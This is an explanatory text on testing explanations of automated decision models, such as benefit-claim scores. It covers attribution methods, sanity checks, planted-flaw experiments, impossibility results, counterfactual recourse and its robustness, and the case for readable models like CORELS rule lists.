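An agency can often choose between contradictory explanations for a particular letter by asking what the reader could do with the reason given. Suppose the agency automatically refuses any claim that scores above 0.60. The invented claim scores 0.90, and the claimant gets a letter with room for only one reason. One of the three recorded facts is a clerical error, and the claimant will check only the record named in the letter.

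| Main reason in the letter | Score if that record is wrong | Outcome after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed report | 0.30 | Accepted |
| Income change | 0.40 | Accepted |
| Address change | 0.70 | Still refused |

If the letter cites the address change, she will check her address record, the only one whose correction could not have helped her. If it cites the missed report but the error is in her income record, she will confirm that she missed the report and may give up, even though she should have won.

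A letter meant to help people find errors should not be limited to one reason. The agency could write: "You missed a report and your income changed. Our system adds a large amount when both happen, and we would have accepted your claim if either record had been different." This is true whichever attribution method the agency prefers, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it with two runs. If a form has space for only one reason, the agency should decide in advance which question that reason must answer and print the question on the form. Otherwise whoever configures the software chooses, and that may be a vendor with an interest in the result.

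### When the methods agree

Agreement between two methods does not prove that both are right. On the invented score, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly only because both start from the all-zero reference and split the joint effect equally. Neither shows that the missed report and the income change matter mainly in combination, and both would attribute nothing to the missed report if the reference claimant had also missed one.

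Related methods can also share a fault. LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered copies of a case, so if the copies are unrealistic, both can produce the same misleading explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its agreement with the plain gradient adds little independent evidence.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the model has a good reason for its output. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that persistent but irrelevant features, such as constant background noise, can produce high agreement between explanation methods. The explanations may even be correct, if the model does rely on the noise. The paper also criticises agreement measures for not testing whether the overlap exceeds chance, which matters for any short list drawn from a small number of inputs.

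## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, so a tester also has to check whether the explanation matches what the model computes. This is called a test of faithfulness.

### Why there is usually no answer key

An agency can check its scores against later reviews, which either find an overpayment or do not, but it has nothing similar to check attributions against. Past claims record facts and outcomes, but not how much weight the model gave each fact. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the same gap for saliency maps, the heat maps that mark the pixels an image model supposedly relied on. They knew which maps were correct only in tasks they had designed so that a model could succeed in just one way.

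An answer key requires an exact question as well as a model whose workings the tester knows. Anyone can read the formula for the invented score, yet three correct calculations gave three different main reasons for the result.

The 2025 benchmark *XAI-Units* tests explanation methods on small networks whose behaviour its designers fixed in advance. For example, two inputs might cancel each other out. A method that fails this test has a fault, but one that passes may still fail on a vendor's model with 315 inputs. Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

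Testers rely on indirect evidence to judge an explanation of the model in use. They damage the model, remove inputs or plant a flaw, then check whether the explanation responds as it should.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that can be run without knowing the correct explanation. The first replaces a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. The researchers randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and measured how similar each new heat map was to the original.

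In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of those labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If an explanation looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it shows nothing about what the correctly trained network learned.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Looking at the maps did not expose the fault, because an outline of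 a bird seems a convincing explanation of why a network answered "bird".

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by value stayed similar if they ignored plus and minus signs. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

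An agency can use the label test on any type of model, including decision trees. The vendor shuffles the outcomes among past claims, retrains the model and explains the same claims again. If changes of address still rank as the top factor with about the same weight, the explanation cannot be showing what the original model learned about error and fraud.

Two later papers dispute how much the weight test proves. Yona and Greenfeld argue that a method can fail the test because of the task used. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map from a random network and a correct map from a trained one may both highlight it. They made new tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for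 the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. It passed the test it had failed before, although the evidence is largely example images.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a method can also pass a randomization check for a bad reason. The usual measure of similarity between two maps gives a very low value when their pixels are unrelated, so a program that produced random noise without using the model would get an excellent result.

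They also argue that a faithful explanation should survive some of the scrambling. If the lower layers of a network ignore the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the output respond to it, so the explanation should still show the surface as unimportant. In another network, where connections carry signals past the scrambled layer, the outputs before and after scrambling remained clearly correlated, so an explanation that changed completely would have misdescribed that network.

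The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as one that even the simplest method should pass. That is reasonable when the tester has randomised the whole model and chosen a task in which the map ought to change. If the model is only partly randomised, some similarity between the maps before and after is no reason to reject a method, and the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods.

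### Removing the inputs named as important

If an explanation correctly identifies which inputs mattered, replacing those inputs should change the model's score more than replacing others. Binder and colleagues tried this on photographs, replacing patches with blurred copies in the order each explanation ranked them. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the result of the scrambling test. An agency that relied on only one of these tests could choose a method that fails the other.

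The main weakness of this test is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. If a tester blurs a patch of an image, the output may drop because the image is unusual, whether or not the model was using that patch. The same can happen when a tester changes a claimant's income but not her tax record, so that the two no longer match. *Back to the Baseline* showed that the choice of replacement values can also change which explanation method scores best.

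In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar images by retraining. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, against 77% with whole images. Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

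But retraining produces a different model from the one that scored the claimant. Suppose the invented score again adds 0.2 for a change of address, and that temporary housing always appears alongside a change of address but is ignored by the model. Without retraining, removing the address change lowers the claimant's score by 0.2, so an explanation that names the address change passes the test. With retraining, the new model can add the 0.2 for temporary housing instead and predict just as well. The explanation then fails, although it was right about the original model. Retraining is useful when an agency wants to know whether it needs to collect a record. To test the explanation in a claimant's notice, the tester should keep the model as it is.

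Either version of the test needs a comparison with inputs picked at random. If replacing the three inputs named in an explanation lowers scores by 0.20 on average, and replacing three random inputs lowers them by 0.18, the explanation is only slightly better than a random pick at identifying the inputs that affect the score.

### Planting a known flaw

A tester can also build a flaw into a model, so that part of what a correct explanation should show is known in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background.

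They then confirmed that the models had learned the flaw. They added the tag to images that a model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with the tag. They treated a model as flawed if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

The table compares heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Every image contains the tag, but only the flawed models rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and those above 0.75 as high.

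| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model was using it. For the dog photographs, the gradient matched the ideal map better when there was no flaw. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to researchers who knew it was there.

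An engineer checking a real model does not know what flaw to look for, and may have no image that contains it. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the flawed and normal models' explanations of ordinary images, and concluded that the methods did not reveal a hidden tag. This result is harder to interpret, because the two models' maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But an engineer would have no normal model to compare hers with, and the difference would not tell her what was wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations do carry information about an unknown flaw, even if people often cannot see it.

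Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median answers for a flawed model.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible flaws | Told about possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
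| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the only group to reject the model was the one that knew it might have a flaw and saw concept scores. These scores measure how much the model's output depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, such as "hospital tag".

All of these experiments used images, and a pasted tag is easier to see than most real faults, but the same design can be used on a benefits model. The vendor can add a meaningless field to the training data, such as the colour of the claim form, and make one colour common among past claims that contained errors. It should check that changing the colour changes the score, then count how often the explanations name the colour. It should also run the same explanations on a model trained without this planted link, because false alarms can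 outnumber correct warnings. Suppose that explanations flag 90% of the fields a model wrongly relies on and 40% of those it ignores. If the model relies on ten of 100 suspicious fields, the explanations would flag nine correctly and 36 by mistake.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Medical studies often seem to have the correct answers that other tests of explanations lack, because doctors can mark where a disease appears. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' outlines. It measured how much the highlighted and outlined areas overlapped, and whether the brightest point fell inside the outline. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. GradCAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between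 GradCAM and the radiologists was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

The doctors' outlines show where the disease is, but the model may have used something else. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A faithful map of such a model might highlight a mark the scanner left in the corner of the image. It would then score zero against the doctors' outline, while an unfaithful map that always highlighted the hip would score well.

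A model can get a low overlap score even when it uses the right part of the image. The usual measure divides the area marked on both maps by the area marked on at least one. If a model relies on only a quarter of a lung shadow to recognise a disease, a perfectly faithful map scores only 0.25 against the outline of the whole shadow.

These studies therefore measure something close to plausibility. They are still useful to a hospital that wants to show doctors where to look, and Saporta and colleagues give it good reason to be careful. But the hospital can't tell from a poor result whether the heat map misrepresents the model or the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and the two problems need different fixes.

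### An attribution can point the wrong way

The tests so far can find faults in particular methods. Some researchers have instead proved that whole families of methods cannot answer certain questions. Consider a model with one input:

f(x) = 3x − 2x²

The reference is x = 0 and the case is x = 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 between them, and x is the only input, so any method whose attributions add up to the change in output must give x an attribution of +1.

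| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |

Raising x to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88, although a reader could easily take +1 to mean that a higher x gives a higher output. If the output were a risk score, someone who reduced x slightly to lower the score would raise it to 1.08. Integrated gradients gives +1 because the slope averages +1 over the path from the reference, even though it is −1 at this case.

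The simpler model f(x) = x also gives an output of 1 and an attribution of +1, but in this model raising x does raise the output. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which of the two models produced it.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) turned this observation into a general result about methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

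Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the output. Let p be her guaranteed chance of being right when the output rises, whatever the model, and q her guaranteed chance when it falls. The theorem says:

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin to decide whether the output rises gives the right answer half the time when it does rise and half the time when it doesn't. Always answering "rises" is right every time in the first case and never in the second. The two rates add up to 1 for both methods, and the attribution guarantees no higher total, so it is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the input at all.

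The proof assumes, first, that the input can vary around the case and that the reference includes values outside that neighbourhood. Second, it assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends further away, which is usually true of moderately sized neural networks. Under these assumptions, one can keep the model unchanged near the case and bend it on the way to the reference until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linear models do not allow such bends, and attributions describe them correctly.

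A guarantee must hold even for the worst model in the family, and the explanation methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and tested the methods on the same questions for changes of up to 10% of an input's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

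Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not a complete method, answers the question reliably if the change to the input is small enough. The theorem therefore does not show that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it. Nor does it show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as they also conclude, because it does not cover disagreement.

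A defender of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of small changes, and that the +1 correctly measures how much higher the output is for the case than for the reference. This is a good reply if the notice explains what the number measures and nobody uses it as advice, but the *Explanation Navigator* interviews showed that in practice people do use it that way.

Another response is to ask the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at randomly chosen values near the case will detect whether one input matters with probability

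1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. Here δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in output worth finding, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs find a real effect 92% of the time. If ten inputs can move together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs. The formula does not apply to models made of decision trees, whose outputs jump. But many facts in a benefits claim have only a few possible values, and a tester can simply try them all.

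A third option is to give one number to a group of inputs instead of a number to each input. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. In the invented example, this supports telling the claimant that a missed report and an income change together added 0.6 to the score, instead of dividing the 0.6 between them.

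### An irrelevant input can come first

The second theoretical objection concerns which inputs decided an output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs. As an illustration, suppose an agency uses this tree to check whether a claimant has had a review in the past year and whether each of three documents is missing: her payslip, bank statement and tenancy agreement. The system sends the claim to a caseworker only if she has had no review and exactly one document is missing. If two or more are missing, it returns the form to her.

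One claimant has had no review and has sent all three documents, so her output is 0 and no caseworker sees the claim. The output would still be 0 if she had had a review. Marques-Silva and Huang call an input like this review irrelevant. An input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of facts that guarantees the output, and here the only such set is the three documents. If any one of them were missing, her claim would go to a caseworker.

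They calculate exact Shapley values by averaging over all 16 combinations of inputs, each equally likely. The review history gets its value as follows.

| Documents already fixed | Fixing "no review" changes the average output by | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

Weighting the changes by their shares gives the review history a value of +0.172, while each document gets −0.120. The irrelevant input therefore has the largest value of the four. Only the last row of the table describes this claimant, and in that row the review history has no effect. Its value comes from the rows that average over people with missing documents.

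To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 possible models with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the models, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one for at least one of the model's 16 cases. But this happens in only about 10% of all cases, and an irrelevant input outranks every other input, as in the example, in only 0.16%. Most of these models have no sensible pattern, so these rates are not estimates for trained models.

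Their conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models goes too far, because it depends on equating importance with relevance. Shapley values measure how a claimant's facts move the output away from an average. Having had no recent review does make a referral more likely when the documents are unknown, so the calculation is correct. But a claimant who sees "no recent review" at the top of the list may think it decided her case.

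The choice of reference can remove the problem or bring it back. Compared with someone who had no review but had lost a payslip, the claimant's output is lower by 1, and the method attributes all of that difference to the payslip. Compared with someone who had lost a payslip and had been reviewed, the claimant's output is the same, since both are 0. The method then gives the review history +0.5 and the payslip −0.5, although the review history is still irrelevant.

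*The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper from the same research group, proposes a repair that keeps Shapley values but redefines what a group of inputs is worth. In one such correction, a group is worth 1 if holding its values fixed guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Each document then gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and the review history gets 0.

This also gives a sensible answer for the invented score if the agency refuses every claim above 0.60. The missed report and the income change guarantee a refusal whatever the address record says, so they get ½ each and the address change gets 0. The ordinary Shapley values were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, which made the address change look nearly as important as the income change, even though correcting the address record would not have prevented the refusal.

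The correction works only with a definite output, such as refusal, and it discards the size of each effect. A guarantee must also hold for every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that no real claimant has. Exact guarantees can be very hard to compute for large models. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) think efficient algorithms for rigorous attributions are unlikely even for some restricted types of model.

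### What a passed test allows an agency to say

None of these test results supports a claim as broad as "our explanations are faithful". The table gives narrower claims that a pass would support, provided the vendor names the model version, the settings and the kind of cases it tested.

| Test passed | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| Scrambling the whole model | The explanation changes when the model loses what it learned |
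| Removing inputs, same model | Replacing the named inputs with these values moves the score more than replacing random ones |
| Removing inputs, retrained model | The named inputs carry information that the remaining ones cannot fully replace |
| Planting a flaw | The explanations reveal this kind of flaw at this rate, with this many false alarms |
| Matching radiologists' outlines | The map points to where doctors see the disease |

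The number of cases tested also limits what a tester can conclude. If she checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a service that makes 1.4 million decisions a year, like the UK's benefit advances, that could still leave up to 14,000 people with a false explanation.

The agency can often check the explanation it gives an individual claimant, rather than rely on the explanation method having passed a general test. If her letter states only what her score would have been with particular facts changed, an official can change those facts in her claim and rerun the model to confirm the score before sending the letter.

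## Checking advice about what would have changed the decision

Rerunning the model with the changed inputs shows whether a counterfactual explanation is true. Counterfactual explanations that language models give of their own decisions are an exception and need separate tests. Even a true explanation may be a poor choice among many, or the claimant may act on it and not get the result it described.

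### How the software finds an answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the definition that much of the later research still uses. The software looks for the case nearest to the claimant's that gets a different output from the model. It keeps the model fixed and solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

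Here x is the claimant's case, x′ is the altered case, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two cases. The software raises the weight λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies among past cases. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change count for less where incomes vary widely. Minimising this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The agency can add limits, such as a rule that age may never fall.

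Wachter and colleagues argue that explaining what would have changed a decision does not require disclosing the model, so it protects trade secrets and spares the claimant an account of millions of weights. She can also use the explanation to see which records to check, what to contest, or what would have to change before she applies again. The Court of Justice took a similar view when it accepted that "what if" information might be enough in CK's case.

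### One claim and two thresholds

The invented score was 0.1 + 0.1M + 0.5MI + 0.2A, where M is a missed report, I is an income change and A is an address change. A claimant with all three scored 0.9. Suppose the agency reviews claims that score 0.5 or more, and later lowers the threshold to 0.35.

| Fact removed | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed report | 0.3 | No review | No review |
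| Income change | 0.4 | No review | Review |
| Address change | 0.7 | Review | Review |

Removing the missed report clears the claim at both thresholds, but removing the address change clears it at neither, although one of the earlier attributions ranked the address change first. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls such cases "reasons without recourse" and shows that American credit notices built from the largest SHAP values can contain them. It proposes ranking each input by the chance that a random change to it would produce the desired decision. Each fact in the invented claim can change in only one way, so at the threshold of 0.5 the missed report and the income change would each score 1 and the address change would score 0.

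### Many valid answers

At the threshold of 0.5, removing either the missed report or the income change is enough to clear the claim, so the choice between them depends on the distance. The suggested distance can't be calculated if fewer than half of past claimants missed a report, because the formula divides by the median absolute deviation, which is then zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases. Suppose that 10% of past claimants missed a report and 40% had an income change. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.49, so removing the missed report has a distance of 3.3 and removing the income change has a distance of 2.0. The software would therefore select the income change, but removing it no longer clears the claim once the threshold falls.

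Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, the changes depended heavily on how they measured the distance between the original and changed data.

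| Distance used | Earlier grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so the unscaled distance gave an impossible answer. For both black students, the final answers included changing their race to white, which showed that the network used race. None of the final answers for the three white students changed their race, although the same network had scored them. Auditors therefore cannot treat an explanation that does not mention race as evidence that the model does not use it.

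The advice also depends on which software produces it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying answers. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a single method can also return several answers. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number of valid answers can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but says this is not necessarily a problem, because the software can rank the answers by relevance.

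Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that whoever sets the ranking then has considerable power over the applicant. A lender could tell her how to qualify for its most profitable loan, and she might never learn how to get a cheaper one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several answers. This helps, but Barocas and colleagues point out that enough answers would reveal the model. An agency that sends only one answer should at least fix the distance and the limits before it sees any claims, and keep the alternatives for an auditor.

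### Impossible changes and side effects

The claimant cannot go back and file the missed report. Knowing that it mattered helps her if the record is wrong or if she wants to avoid a review next time, but it doesn't give her a way to clear the current claim.

Other changes are possible but affect several inputs at once. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and time in the current job. Suppose it awards one point for each £1,000 of income and two for each year in the job, and requires 50 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for six years has 42 points. The software correctly reports that an income of £38,000 would be enough. But if she moves to a job that pays £38,000, her years in the job reset to zero and she has only 38 points, fewer than before. If she stays and gets a raise of £2,000 a year, she qualifies after two years, when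 her income is £34,000.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows that ignoring the side effects of a change can also make advice too demanding. In its example, a bank lends if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. According to one counterfactual, she would qualify with a salary of $100,000 and the same savings. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her savings, so she needs a raise of only $10,000 instead of $25,000.

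Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, using a causal model of how each input affects the others. They tested this on 50 people in the German credit data who had received unfavourable predictions. Ordinary counterfactual advice required 39% more effort on average than causal advice for a logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. They had already proved that the best causal advice never requires more effort if the causal model is right, so the experiment could show only the size of the gap. That size depends on their formula for effort and on a causal model with only four inputs.

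In practice nobody knows the true causal model, and *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) acknowledges that researchers have to infer it from data with additional assumptions. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because they are hard to build. They also had a different use in mind, helping people find errors in their data. Correcting a wrong address does not change anyone's income, so it is reasonable to alter one input and hold the rest fixed. The causal objection is strong when the same statement is used as advice on what to do next.

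A counterfactual also describes only one altered case, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a person may fall short of it or overshoot it. For example, a credit model might give higher scores for two to four years in a job but not for five. Before sending advice about an amount or a length of time, the agency should run the model on values between the claimant's current value and the recommended value, and on some values beyond the recommended one.

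### Changing the input but not the fact behind it

If an agency relies on claimants to report changes of income, a woman who learns that her income change triggered a review could avoid another review by not reporting the next change. The model would then receive I = 0 and give her a lower score, but her income would still have changed and the agency might overpay her. Filing her reports on time would also lower her score and would help prevent the overpayment.

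*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that how long advice works depends on whether following it changes a cause of the outcome or only a sign of it. In the paper's example, a company's model favours job applicants who have a software engineering degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. An applicant can earn the degree, or use a tool that posts automatic updates every day. If many choose the tool, GitHub activity stops being a sign of skill, and a retrained model may ignore it, so the company would reject people who had followed its advice.

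One study tested whether advice from three methods still worked after people had followed it and the model had been refitted. Ordinary counterfactuals often stopped working, and so did causal advice of the kind Karimi and colleagues propose, because it aims only to change the prediction. Advice that aimed to improve the outcome itself, by changing its causes, remained valid across a wide range of simulated settings. It also requires causal knowledge, but an agency may know enough to see that timely reports prevent overpayments and that concealing a change of income does not.

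### When the model changes

A change to the model, unrelated to claimants' behaviour, can also make advice invalid. The search stops at the nearest case with the desired output, which usually lies just past the point where the decision changes, so a small change to the model can reverse the decision for that case. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, then made 200 changed versions of every network by retraining it on different data, changing its design or slightly altering its weights. Advice from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid for 52% to 68% of the changed versions on average, depending on the dataset.

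Several newer methods make advice last longer. The table compares some of them on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. The last column gives the average change per input, relative to how much that input typically varies.

| Method | How it tries to make advice last | Advice still valid | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It does not | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the network's weights | 95% | 0.36 |
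| BetaRCE | Tests a sample of retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | Moves towards past cases with stable outputs | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a stricter test | 100% | 1.37 |

The strict version of RobX required about three times as much change as the ordinary method, and its advice lasted no longer than the balanced version's. On a breast cancer dataset, advice from APΔS survived 94% of small changes to the model's weights but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. It did much better elsewhere, where it seems to make advice durable without requiring extra change.

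A vendor's guarantee is therefore of little use unless it specifies the kind of change it covers. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, small changes to the weights altered 0.95% of predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) offers a formal guarantee for a change of a given size, so a buyer would need to know whether the agency's updates stay within that size. The benchmark's eight kinds of change did not include a new threshold, which an agency can introduce overnight. The benchmark also used only neural networks with numeric inputs, so its percentages may not apply to a tree model of benefit claims.

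*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that lets the user set a minimum for the average probability a group of models gives to the desired outcome. Raising this minimum should keep advice valid for longer, but *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) finds a trade-off between how well advice holds up when the model changes and how much effort it takes to follow. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) argues that robust methods prepare for a single limited change, whereas real models keep changing, and proposes repairing advice after each update. This keeps the agency's records current, but someone who has spent six months following the old advice may have to start on something else.

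### Who should bear the cost of an update

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that making advice more demanding puts the whole burden on the person who receives it. They tested three robust methods on 39 datasets. Advice that stayed valid longer tended to steer people towards the circumstances most common among past favourable cases, which mostly reflect how the majority lives. On most of the datasets where they could compare groups, it also went with larger gaps between groups in the effort needed to follow the advice.

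They propose that the system's owner train several equally good models at each update and use the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If one person's advice has a probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the chance that at least one of k models preserves it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each model independently has a 60% chance of preserving a claimant's advice, the chance that at least one does is 94% with three models and over 99.9% with ten. But the agency has to choose one model for everyone. If 1,000 claimants each had a 60% chance and their results were independent of each other, the best of ten models would preserve only about 62% of the advice. In the experiments, choosing among ten models noticeably raised the share of advice that survived, probably because some models were more favourable to many people. An agency should check whether such a model also misses more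 overpayments.

As a more direct remedy, Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for the person concerned, or promising her the result if she meets the stated terms within a fixed period. In the worked example, the agency might promise that a claim like hers, but without an income change, would not go to review. It would have to leave that claim out of review at a score of 0.4, even after lowering the threshold to 0.35. This could let some overpayments through, but the agency can limit the loss by setting an end date. The promise should cover only selection by the score, so that caseworkers can still open a review if they have other evidence.

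## Deciding whether to buy a readable model instead

Most of the tests so far deal with explanations of models that nobody can read. An agency can avoid depending on such explanations by buying a readable model, or by buying an opaque one and measuring its results to justify using it.

### The case for a readable model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even an explanation that reproduces every output can misstate how the model reached them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race because race had an effect in the linear model. Rudin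 replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

Her alternative for predicting reoffending is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
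| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| 4 | Otherwise | No arrest |

On the same data, this list had similar rates of both kinds of error to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of them. It found this list in under a minute.

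A defence lawyer can see that the list predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a 24-year-old with three offences, and can dispute this. A judge can see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

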